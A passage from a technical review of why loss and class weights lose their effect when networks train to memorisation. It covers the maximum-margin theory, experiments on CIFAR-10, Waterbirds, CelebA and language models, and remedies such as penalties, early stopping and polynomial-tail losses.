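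Some systems learn the weights together with the classifier. Xu and colleagues expect these weights to converge to a constant once the classifier separates the data, and the weights did so in their small experiments.

### Where the argument stops applying

Whether the weights fade depends mostly on whether the model can separate the data. Xu and colleagues show that if a linear model can't separate all the data, its parameters split into two parts. One part grows as before and is unaffected by the weights. The other part, which handles the conflicting examples, converges to a finite solution that depends on the weights.

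If we add ten patients at x = 0 to the two-patient example, one with pneumonia and nine healthy, no function of x can classify all ten correctly. All ten get the score b, because ax is zero at x = 0. Under exponential loss, b tends to ½ ln(99/9) = 1.2 with the weights and to ½ ln(1/9) = −1.1 without them. However long training lasts, the weighted model predicts pneumonia for all ten, and the unweighted model predicts that all ten are healthy.

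Such conflicts are rare for a large network, because two X-rays are almost never identical. Conflicts can return when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. *Thumb on the Scale* studies loss weighting in this setting by retraining only a network's last layer.

The exponential tail is essential to the maximum-margin argument, because it turns a multiplication into a shift. For a weight c and a margin m,

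c · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c)),

so the weight only moves the margin by ln c, and growing margins make any fixed shift negligible. With a loss that falls as 1/m, the weight divides the margin by c, and that proportion stays the same however large the margins become. Wang and colleagues built a remedy on such losses. Squared error has no exponential tail, but in the linear case Zhai and colleagues analysed, weights drop out for a different reason, because training can reach only one exact fit.

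The fading of the weights depends just as much on the parameters growing. A strong penalty on large parameters or ending training early stops this growth, so the weights keep some effect. Zhai and colleagues found that a penalty too weak to raise the training loss noticeably makes little difference. Xu and colleagues report that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

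The training algorithm also matters. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data but did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches. They report that for AdaGrad, a related method, the classifier it converges to can depend on the starting point and step size. The duplication argument doesn't prove that weights become irrelevant under such methods, although Byrd and Lipton saw the weights' effect fade under Adam as well.

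All the results about vanishing weights concern the end of training. Zhai and colleagues' title is broader than their theorems, which show that weighted and ordinary training end with nearly the same model, not that the two are equally good earlier in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) find that weighted and ordinary training of a simplified network with squared error finish with the same outputs, but the network learns to tell the rare classes apart much sooner with weighting.

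Training to the limit with cross-entropy may produce a poor model, with or without weights. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a well-specified model with more parameters than examples. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without bound, because the model becomes ever more confident in its mistakes. If training stops at a suitable point, the loss approaches its minimum as the sample grows. The parameter growth that cancels the effect of the weights thus also makes the predicted probabilities unreliable, and a hospital would need those probabilities to apply its costs after training.

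## Experiments on weighted training of neural networks, 2018 to 2025

The theorems about how weights lose their effect describe training that never ends, and the strongest of them cover only linear models. Byrd and Lipton were the first to study whether weights also lose their effect in practical networks, in experiments they released in 2018 and published in 2019. Later researchers ran similar tests on rare groups within a class. Most of this work predates 2025, and its largest networks had around 100 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

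### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton began with two separable clouds of 512 points each in a plane. They trained a logistic regression and a small network for 10,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Early in training, different example weights produced different decision boundaries, but the boundaries later converged near the maximum-margin line.

In their main test, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10. They used 17 weightings, with ratios in powers of two from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. With each weighting, they trained the network for 1,000 epochs from each of nine random starting points. The weights were not based on real error costs or class frequencies. They set each ratio by lowering the weight of one class, which avoids the oversized steps that An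 and colleagues found with large weights.

They then recorded what share of the test images each network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share rose and fell with the weight on dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the share had no clear relationship to the weight, whether the images showed cats and dogs, came from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes or consisted of random noise. All the networks classified between 80% and 85% of the cats and dogs correctly.

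If the weights stood for real costs, mistaking a dog for a cat might cost 256 and the reverse mistake 1. A network that misclassified 17.5% of each class in the test set, which has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, would then have a total cost of about 45,000. Labelling every picture a dog would cost only 1,000.

Networks can predict the same number of dogs and still disagree about which pictures show them, so Byrd and Lipton also compared individual labels. For each weighting, they took a majority vote among the nine networks. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, the figure was 78%. On images from the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weighting therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a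 vote among nine networks cancels out some of the randomness that remains in single networks.

In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton came closer to measuring costs by scoring the test images with the same class weights they used in training. They trained a two-layer network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave one class up to 90% of the total weight. Weighted training improved the weighted test score early on, but the benefit then wore off. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. An earlier study that used weights on CIFAR-10 had stopped after 10 epochs, too early to see the decline.

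The pattern was similar for text. Byrd and Lipton took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights still influenced its predictions after three or four epochs, which is how long practitioners usually train BERT on a new task.

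In all these experiments, networks with extreme weights began to converge on the same predictions only long after they had fitted every training label. The effect of the weights therefore fades gradually after the network memorises the labels, as in the two-patient example. If the linear theory carries over to networks, a small effect should remain even after 1,000 epochs, but the variation between random starts may have hidden it.

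### The test with flipped labels

A perfect classifier of cats and dogs would make no mistakes, so its decisions would be the same whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton recognised that this might explain their result, so they repeated the test after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class.

With flipped labels, the weights should matter a great deal. A photograph that plainly shows a cat now has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog". If dog labels have a weight of w and cat labels a weight of 1, predicting "dog" for this photograph has the lower expected weighted error when

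0.05w > 0.95,

which means when w is above 19. At a ratio of 32:1 or more, the best classifier by this measure would label every image a dog.

The weights had little effect on the share of images that the networks classified as dogs, because each network could still fit every training image, including the mislabelled ones. This rules out the explanation that the weights failed only because the classes were distinct. The test differs from medical data, though, because random label flips affect clear and unclear images equally, whereas doctors' doubts about X-rays are concentrated in borderline cases.

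### Penalties, batch normalisation and dropout

The weights kept some of their effect when Byrd and Lipton added an L2 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. On the artificial points, both models then assigned less of the plane to the class with the lower weight. On the photographs, the final share classified as dogs again varied with the weights. Dropout didn't preserve the weights' effect, probably because it doesn't limit the growth of the parameters as the penalty does.

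Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this way of restoring the weights' effect. The effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with costs. A hospital that chose a weight of 99 would get a different trade-off between misses and false alarms at each penalty strength.

Batch normalisation also preserved some of the weights' effect. It rescales the values passing between a network's layers, using the mean and spread of each small batch of examples. Byrd and Lipton trained a residual network, a type of image network with shortcuts between layers, and the weights still influenced its predictions after 1,000 epochs. When they removed batch normalisation, the residual network behaved like the plain convolutional network.

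Byrd and Lipton left open why the effect of the weights fades less with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation cancels the growth of the parameters in most layers, but not in the final layer, where they still became large, so the explanation for the L2 penalty doesn't apply there. Since residual networks normally include batch normalisation, the effect of the weights may fade less in common practice than in the main test.

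### Removing examples

Byrd and Lipton also tested weights in their most common use, correcting for class frequency. They removed some of the training images of one class and lowered the weight of the other class by the same factor. Without weights, the networks assigned more of the test images to the larger class, and adding the weights did not correct this.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose 5,000 cats and 50 dogs lie along a line, with the two classes well apart. Within each class, the examples thin out exponentially towards the other class, on a scale of 1 unit. On average, the furthest of 5,000 such examples lies ln(5,000/50) = 4.6 units further out than the furthest of 50. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the outermost cat and the outermost dog, so it lies 2.3 units closer to the dogs than it would with equal numbers. Giving the dogs a weight of 100 doesn't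 move the outermost examples, so the boundary stays where it is. Deleting 4,950 cats at random usually removes the outermost ones and, on average, brings the boundary back to the middle.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that deleting training data moves the boundary of a maximum-margin classifier in the right direction when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. How far the boundary moves depends on the shape of those tails, so deletion may not give a memorising classifier the shift that a particular cost ratio requires.

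### Rare groups and memorisation

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found a larger benefit from deletion. A spurious correlation is a link between a class and a feature that doesn't define it. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier can label most images correctly from the background alone, but it will then mislabel waterbirds over land.

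Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, so the weights were not error costs. They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies worst.

Their second dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men. For CelebA they trained residual networks of different widths. For Waterbirds they trained logistic regressions on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The worst-group accuracies were:

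| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, weighted | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Large models, weighted | under 40% | at most 57.6% |
| Large models, unweighted | under 50% | about 56% |

Unlike the best small models, the large weighted models fit all the training data. Once the models could memorise the rare groups, weighting helped little or not at all. Sagawa and colleagues then deleted examples until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA examples reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points higher than the best weighted model trained on all the data.

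Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images, and 240 of them show a bird over the wrong background (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). A model that relies on the background must memorise those 240. If a model that relies on the bird gets 10% of all images wrong, because birds are harder to recognise than backgrounds, it must memorise about 480. If training favours solutions that memorise less, it will produce the model that relies on the background.

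Weighting doesn't change how many images each model must memorise, but deleting images from the larger groups does. The smallest group has 56 images, so the balanced dataset has four groups of 56, or 224 images. Half of these now have the wrong background, so the model that relies on the background must memorise 112 images, while the model that recognises birds must memorise only about 22. Training then favours the model that recognises birds.

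Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier with one input for the true feature, one for the spurious feature and many inputs of pure noise. The classifier can use the noise to memorise individual examples, but each memorised example lengthens its parameter vector. The squared length needed to separate the data grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the true one. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest parameter vector that separates the data, so it uses the spurious feature when the minority is small enough. Its error rate in the worst group is then at least two thirds, whether or not the training examples are weighted.

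The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with no more than one minority example in 2,001, but in simulations a minority of 10% was enough for large models to do worse than small ones. The best small model had a worst-group error rate of 28.5%, against about 55% for the largest models. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature was replaced by noise. The explanation also depends on the spurious feature being less noisy than the true one. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network might rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, for example because the true rule is more complicated.

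### Deletion and resampling after tuning

Sagawa and colleagues made few adjustments to the training settings when they compared methods. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. They fine-tuned pretrained networks, training them further on a new task. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In CivilComments the task is to recognise toxic comments, and in MultiNLI it is to tell whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

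What they call reweighting is a form of resampling. It draws examples from rare groups more often and leaves the loss unchanged. The probabilities came from class or group frequencies, not error costs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best settings:

| | Ordinary training | Groups balanced by resampling | Groups balanced by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
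| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |

After careful tuning, resampling worked about as well as deletion. The best settings for resampling usually combined a small step size, a strong regularisation penalty and few epochs, all of which limit memorisation.

Idrissi and colleagues then considered only runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The average for resampling fell by 12 points to 66.4%, and ordinary training fell to 64.1%, so resampling lost about half its advantage over ordinary training. Deletion fell by only 1.5 points, to 77.3%. These results agree with Byrd and Lipton's, although the text models trained for seven epochs and may have been far from the limit that the theorems describe.

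Deletion worked less well when Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes and ignored the groups within them. Its average worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, below that of ordinary training, while resampling by class reached 76.2%. Random deletion from a large class can remove most of a rare group inside it. Idrissi and colleagues still recommend trying deletion by group first, because it depends less on the penalty and on when training stops, and because it is faster, taking five minutes per epoch compared with 33 for resampling.

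### Larger pretrained networks in 2024

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested newer pretrained networks and trained them until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual. They balanced classes rather than groups, and compared deleting examples, resampling them and weighting the loss.

On CelebA and CivilComments, where the larger class outnumbers the smaller by about 6:1 and 8:1, worst-group accuracy changed in almost the same way during training with weighting as with resampling. It fell sharply and ended no higher than without balancing. An and colleagues had found resampling more stable than weighting, but in these experiments it did not prevent the drop.

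LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the rare group in the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA, because each of those examples was weighted so heavily. Such overfitting could make a weighted network worse than an unweighted one, whereas if the weights only faded, the two would end up about equally good. Both mechanisms may be at work, and they leave the theory to future research.

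Their results also help explain why deletion by class is unreliable. In CelebA, the only very small group is in the smaller class, so deletion left it intact, and worst-group accuracy improved. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a rare group, landbirds over water. Deletion cut that group from 184 images to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, deleting part of the larger class and resampling the rest. The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). Deletion alone remained the best on CelebA (74.1%).

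### A small replication in 2025

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo and Truong (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's test on cats and dogs. They used the same type of network and arbitrary class weights of up to 128:1, but trained for 500 epochs from only three random starts. The differences between weightings disappeared by about epoch 230. From then on, all the networks gave the label "dog" to about half of the cat and dog images, about 30% of the images from other classes, and almost none of the random noise images.

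As in the original study, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect and dropout did not. But the penalty did not help when Vo and Truong removed images from one class, creating imbalances of up to 16:1, and used weights to correct for them. They suspect that the different sizes of their training sets may have affected this result. The result is weak evidence that penalties fail on imbalanced data, because each setting had only three runs, but it shows that a penalty that works in one setting may not work in another.

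In a simpler experiment, they drew two interlocking crescents of points, which a straight line can't separate. The weights had a lasting effect on logistic regression, which had to misclassify some points, but no lasting effect on a small network that could separate the crescents. When one crescent had ten times as many points as the other, however, weights improved both models, and the improvement remained after 10,000 epochs. Vo and Truong used much smaller steps than Byrd and Lipton, so the network may not have trained long enough for the effect to fade.

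Another experiment in the same study tested weights that correct for a shift in the inputs. The networks had to tell animals from vehicles after training on a different mix of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Validation accuracy was about 50% with or without weights, no better than guessing, so we can't tell from it whether the weights work.

### From worst-group accuracy to costs

None of these experiments on memorising networks used real error costs, and higher worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean a lower total cost. In Sagawa and colleagues' test on CelebA, deletion greatly reduced errors on blond men but raised the overall error rate to 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best large unweighted network. Among 10,000 people in the same proportions as the training data, about 85 would be blond men. Deletion would prevent between 30 and 72 errors on them, depending on how many the unweighted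 network makes, and cause about 700 more errors on everyone else. It would lower the total cost only if an error on a blond man cost at least 10 to 23 times as much as any other error.

Kang and Mussmann did use weights based on error costs, but these brought no consistent gain on their real data. Memorisation is probably not the main reason, because most of their comparisons kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a classifier on its outputs, which leaves far less room to memorise. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced costs much more than any cost-based method did with the network fixed. Kang and Mussmann suggest that fine-tuning may also let the network learn features that predict the costs, so that weights begin to help. But fine-tuning also gives the network more capacity to memorise its training examples, so the effect of the weights could fade if training continues for long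 enough.

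## Stopping early and penalising large parameters

Cost weights lose their influence over a memorising network because its parameters keep growing. Engineers can limit this growth by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early.

Take the earlier example of two patients, one with pneumonia at x = 1 and a weight of 99, and one healthy at x = −1 and a weight of 1. Add an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the exponential loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In terms of the margins u (pneumonia) and v (healthy), the total is

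99e^(−u) + e^(−v) + (λ/4)(u² + v²),

and setting its slopes to zero gives

ue^u = 198/λ and ve^v = 2/λ.

Both margins are now finite, so the gap between them stays visible however long training lasts:

| Penalty λ | Margin, pneumonia | Margin, healthy | Final boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 0.85 | −0.64 |
| 0.01 | 7.83 | 3.93 | −0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 12.01 | 7.84 | −0.21 |

Without weights, the boundary would be at 0 for every λ. Stopping early works in much the same way as the penalty, because training ends before the margins grow large. In the version without a penalty, the boundary was at −0.66 when t = 1, close to the final position for λ = 1, and at −0.30 when t = 100, close to the final position for λ = 0.01.

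Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this remedy because the boundary moves with the penalty, even though the cost ratio is 99 in every row of the table. A hospital that weakened the penalty from 1 to 0.01 would have to raise the weight on pneumonia from 99 to more than 6 million to keep the boundary at −0.64.

A hospital can get around the problem by trying many combinations of weight, penalty and stopping time, and keeping the one with the lowest total cost on separate validation data. Each miss counts as 99 and each false alarm as 1 in that total, but the best training weight may be far from 99. The validation data must include a good number of sick patients. With only ten, the choice of settings can depend on a single extra miss, which adds as much to the total as 99 false alarms.

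### Strong penalties in real networks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how much these limits matter for group DRO, the method that keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss. They fine-tuned a residual network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. The usual penalty coefficient for the residual network is 0.0001. Their strong penalties were 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

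| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, default settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, default settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

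With default settings, every network correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, although it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

Under a strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones they missed. On the CelebA training data, ordinary training got only 40.4% of the worst group right, while group DRO got 93.4%. A penalty without weights is therefore bad for rare groups. But on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty either lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged, and only early stopping helped.

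Group DRO sets its own weights during training, so a hospital can't use it to express a cost ratio of 99 to 1. Sagawa and colleagues also tested fixed weights, inversely proportional to group frequency, by sampling every group equally often. After they tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method, fixed weights raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it slightly on MultiNLI, from 66.4% to 64.8%. The two large gains may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues later got much higher accuracies on both datasets by tuning ordinary training alone.

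Even with a strong penalty, the network generalised less well to some groups than to others. On Waterbirds, accuracy under group DRO was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This gave small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A small class may need more weight than its frequency suggests, because the network generalises less well from a few examples.

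*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) helps to explain why weights matter more when some training error remains. It divides the possible inputs into regions, one around each training example. Part of the network's expected error is then the sum of its squared training errors, each multiplied by the share of the population in that example's region. If one of 1,000 training X-rays represents 5% of a clinic's patients, its error counts 50 times as much in the clinic as in the ordinary training loss. Weights can correct this mismatch, but so can longer training if it makes all the errors small enough.

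### Why weighting helps early in training

Limiting training time also preserves a benefit of weighting that has little to do with shifting the decision boundary. Zhao and Thrampoulidis worked out how weights change the order in which their simplified network learns.

Their network has two layers. Instead of processing images, it has a freely adjustable vector for each training example, which stands for whatever representation a large network could learn. A final layer turns these vectors into class scores, and training fits the scores to a label matrix that records the class of each example. With two common and two rare classes, the label matrix breaks down into three features:

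- the difference between the two common classes
- the difference between common and rare classes
- the difference between the two rare classes

Each feature has a strength σ, its singular value in the label matrix. If a common class has R times as many examples as a rare one, the three strengths are in the ratio √R : √((R + 1)/2) : 1.

Both layers start close to zero. Each layer grows along a feature at a rate proportional to σ times the other layer's current size, so the feature grows exponentially until it nears full strength. This takes time proportional to 1/σ, so the network takes √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones.

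Zhao and Thrampoulidis then weight each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. For R = 10, their formulas give these learning times, in units of the longest one:

| Feature | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Common classes from each other | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare classes | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Rare classes from each other | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the delay between learning the first feature and the last grows without limit as R increases, but weighting keeps it to at most 41% of the time taken to learn the first feature. The weights don't change the end point, because the network can reproduce the label matrix exactly.

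They saw the same order in a small convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on MNIST handwritten digits. Two digits had 100 training examples each and two had 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until around step 183. With weights, it had learned all four classes about equally well by step 70.

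The experiment matches the theory only loosely. It used full inverse-frequency weights of 10 to 1, whereas the theory uses about 3.2 to 1. The timing also depended on which digits were rare. When 0 and 1 were the rare classes, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start, probably because they are easy to recognise. But for every choice of rare digits that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried, the network learned the rare classes sooner with weighting than without it.

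A class with a large error cost should benefit in the same way. A hospital that can train a detector only briefly would then get one that has at least learned to recognise pneumonia. That detector may still make the wrong trade-off at a cost ratio of 99 to 1, and the theory doesn't relate the best stopping time to the costs.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to prevent memorisation is to train fewer parameters. In last-layer retraining, engineers freeze all of a trained network except its final linear layer, then refit that layer on new data. If the new examples sufficiently outnumber the layer's inputs, the layer cannot classify them all correctly, so the cost weights can influence which errors it makes.

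*Thumb on the Scale* derives the weight that gives two classes equal error rates in this situation. The analysis assumes squared error and classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common class, and let δ = d/n be the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class should be

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

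The leading term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the rest is a correction for the size of the model. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of rare and common examples, the formula simplifies to

ρ = (n₋ − d/2) / (n₊ − d/2).

It is as if fitting the layer used up d/2 examples from each class and the weight had to balance the rest. If the rare class has d/2 examples or fewer, no weight can equalise the error rates.

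Suppose a layer has 200 inputs and the hospital has 800 healthy and 200 sick patients. The inverse-frequency weight is 4, but the formula gives 700/100 = 7. If the centres of the two clouds are four standard deviations apart, the paper's equations give these error rates:

| Method | Sick patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.36% | 1.67% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.65% | 4.09% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.51% | 5.51% |
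| Deleting 600 healthy patients | 9.12% | 9.12% |

Weighting clearly works better than deletion here, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse in networks that memorised their data. Deletion leaves only 400 examples for 200 inputs, which makes the fit much noisier.

In this example, correcting the weight from 4 to 7 barely helps the sick patients and raises the error rate for healthy ones by more than a third. The paper proves that its weight minimises the higher of the two error rates, but the proof assumes that a larger weight always helps the rare class, which is not always true. With 350 inputs, the formula gives a weight of 25 and an error rate of 10.3% for both classes, whereas the same equations with a weight of 4 give 9.1% for sick patients and 5.8% for healthy ones. The larger weight makes the fit so dependent on the 200 sick patients that the error rate rises for both groups.

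Tests on photographs gave the formula some support. The researchers retrained the last layer of a residual network to recognise straight hair in CelebA, and to tell aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10. A few combinations of the layer's inputs carried almost all the variation, so instead of counting every input they used an effective d of 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. With only 20 examples, the formula's weights gave better worst-class accuracy than inverse-frequency weights on both datasets. But 20 CIFAR-10 examples include only one or two aeroplanes, so those results varied a lot between samples. With 1,000 CelebA examples, the correction almost vanishes, and neither weight was the best.

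The formula is designed to produce equal error rates, so a hospital can't simply insert its misclassification costs. The right weight probably still depends on the amount of data per parameter when the goal is to minimise those costs.

### Language models that see most text once

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge collections of text. During pretraining, the main stage of training, they usually see most passages only once. Their loss also stays well above zero because text is unpredictable. For both reasons, example weights should keep their effect.

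Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, provide the most direct evidence. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven eighths from web pages and one eighth from mathematics problems with solutions. Every run used the same text in the same order, and only the weight on the mathematics differed. Doubling this weight raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights improved performance on mathematics further but eventually lowered the MMLU score, the kind of trade-off that weights produce in a model too small to fit all its data.

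Li and colleagues then let the weights adjust themselves, in proportion to one over the square root of each subject's recent loss. They added computer code to the mixture and trained for longer:

| | 120 billion tokens, no weights | 120 billion, weights | 240 billion, no weights | 240 billion, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.5% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.8% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 46.8% |
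| MATH (harder mathematics) | 13.8% | 20.2% | 15.8% | 24.8% |
| HumanEval (code) | 15.9% | 21.3% | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| MBPP (code) | 9.4% | 12.2% | 9.8% | 15.4% |

All five gains were larger after 240 billion tokens than after 120 billion, whereas they would have shrunk if the weights were losing their effect. The text collections were bigger than the amounts used, so there was little need to repeat any passage, although the mathematics collection contained different solutions to the same questions.

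Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences on MMLU could be due to chance. The gains in mathematics are much larger and appeared with three different training algorithms. But the weights applied to whole subjects, and nobody assigned a cost to any particular mistake.

Li and colleagues explain the gains with a linear model in which the weights act as a separate learning rate for each subject. Because that model could eventually fit both subjects exactly, the weights affect how fast it learns but not where it ends up, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's network. The advantage might therefore disappear in a far longer run, especially one that repeated its data.

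Weights don't always help in pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes experiments on synthetic tasks that weighted the training tasks as if they were spread evenly over their range. The benefit was negligible for one family of task distributions. A family with heavier tails showed a small benefit, mainly when the test tasks were very different from the training tasks.

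### Fine-tuning over several passes

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and often goes through it several times, so a large model can memorise it. Penalties matter a great deal when text repeats. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a standard language model with a billion parameters went through the same billion tokens 96 times, and it did much worse on validation data without weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

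Repetition can also turn a useful weighting into a harmful one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained translation models on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. In one setting, the model saw Romanian about 20 times as often as its share of the data, and it began to overfit the Romanian pairs before it had finished learning French. Multiplying the Romanian loss instead of repeating the examples slowed training, because the training steps varied more in size, but both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. To reduce overfitting, they heavily favoured the languages with less data for the first half of training and then returned to the natural proportions, which amounts to stopping the weighting early while training continues.

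Weights affect language models during ordinary fine-tuning. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compares weighting whole examples with weighting individual tokens when fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mathematics. Weighting examples worked well, but weighting tokens made it hard for the model to learn the mathematics, probably because unfamiliar tokens received weights close to zero. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives one weight to the tokens in a user's request and another to those in the answer. The best pair of weights differed between models and between datasets, much as the best class weight depends on the penalty.

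There is little evidence on whether such effects fade with more passes. The closest test is Byrd and Lipton's with BERT, where the class weights took more than 100 passes to lose their influence. Developers often stop well before that. For example, the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model fine-tuned for three passes, with each example weighted by its quality. After three passes the weights probably still affect the model, but today's models are far larger than BERT and may memorise a small dataset in fewer passes.

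## Loss functions that keep the effect of weights

Penalties and early stopping keep cost weights working by limiting the growth of a network's parameters. Changing the loss function can also preserve the effect of the cost weights, even in a network that trains to the end. Wang and colleagues, who showed that copying examples leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, argue that the weights lose their effect because cross-entropy has an exponential tail, not because the network has too many parameters.

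### Losses with a polynomial tail

Their replacement falls as a power of the margin m. Above a switching point β, the loss is

1 / [m − (β − 1)]^α,

where α is a positive number that sets how steeply the tail falls. Below β, it can be any decreasing loss that keeps the whole curve smooth and convex, such as a rescaled cross-entropy. With α = 1 and β = 1, the tail is simply 1/m.

For a linear classifier on separable data, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the direction that minimises

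Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

among the parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. Here wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin. The limit therefore depends on the weights, unlike the maximum-margin classifier. It doesn't depend on the starting point, on β or on the shape of the loss below β, because every margin eventually passes β.

In the two-patient example, u is the margin of the pneumonia patient, who has a weight of 99, and v is the margin of the healthy one. With α = 1 the sum is 99/u + 1/v, and fixing the length of the parameter vector fixes u² + v². At the minimum, the slopes 99/u² and 1/v² are in the same ratio as u and v, so

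u³/v³ = 99 and u/v = 99^(1/3) ≈ 4.6.

This puts the boundary at x = −(4.6 − 1)/(4.6 + 1) = −0.64. It stays there however long training lasts, whereas with exponential loss it drifts back towards 0. For other values of α the margins are in the ratio 99^(1/(α + 2)), so a steeper tail weakens the effect of the weights. The boundary is at −0.52 for α = 2 and −0.37 for α = 4.

The polynomial loss also never reaches zero, so training can't end at an exact fit, which is how weights drop out under squared error.

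### Why the weights are cubed

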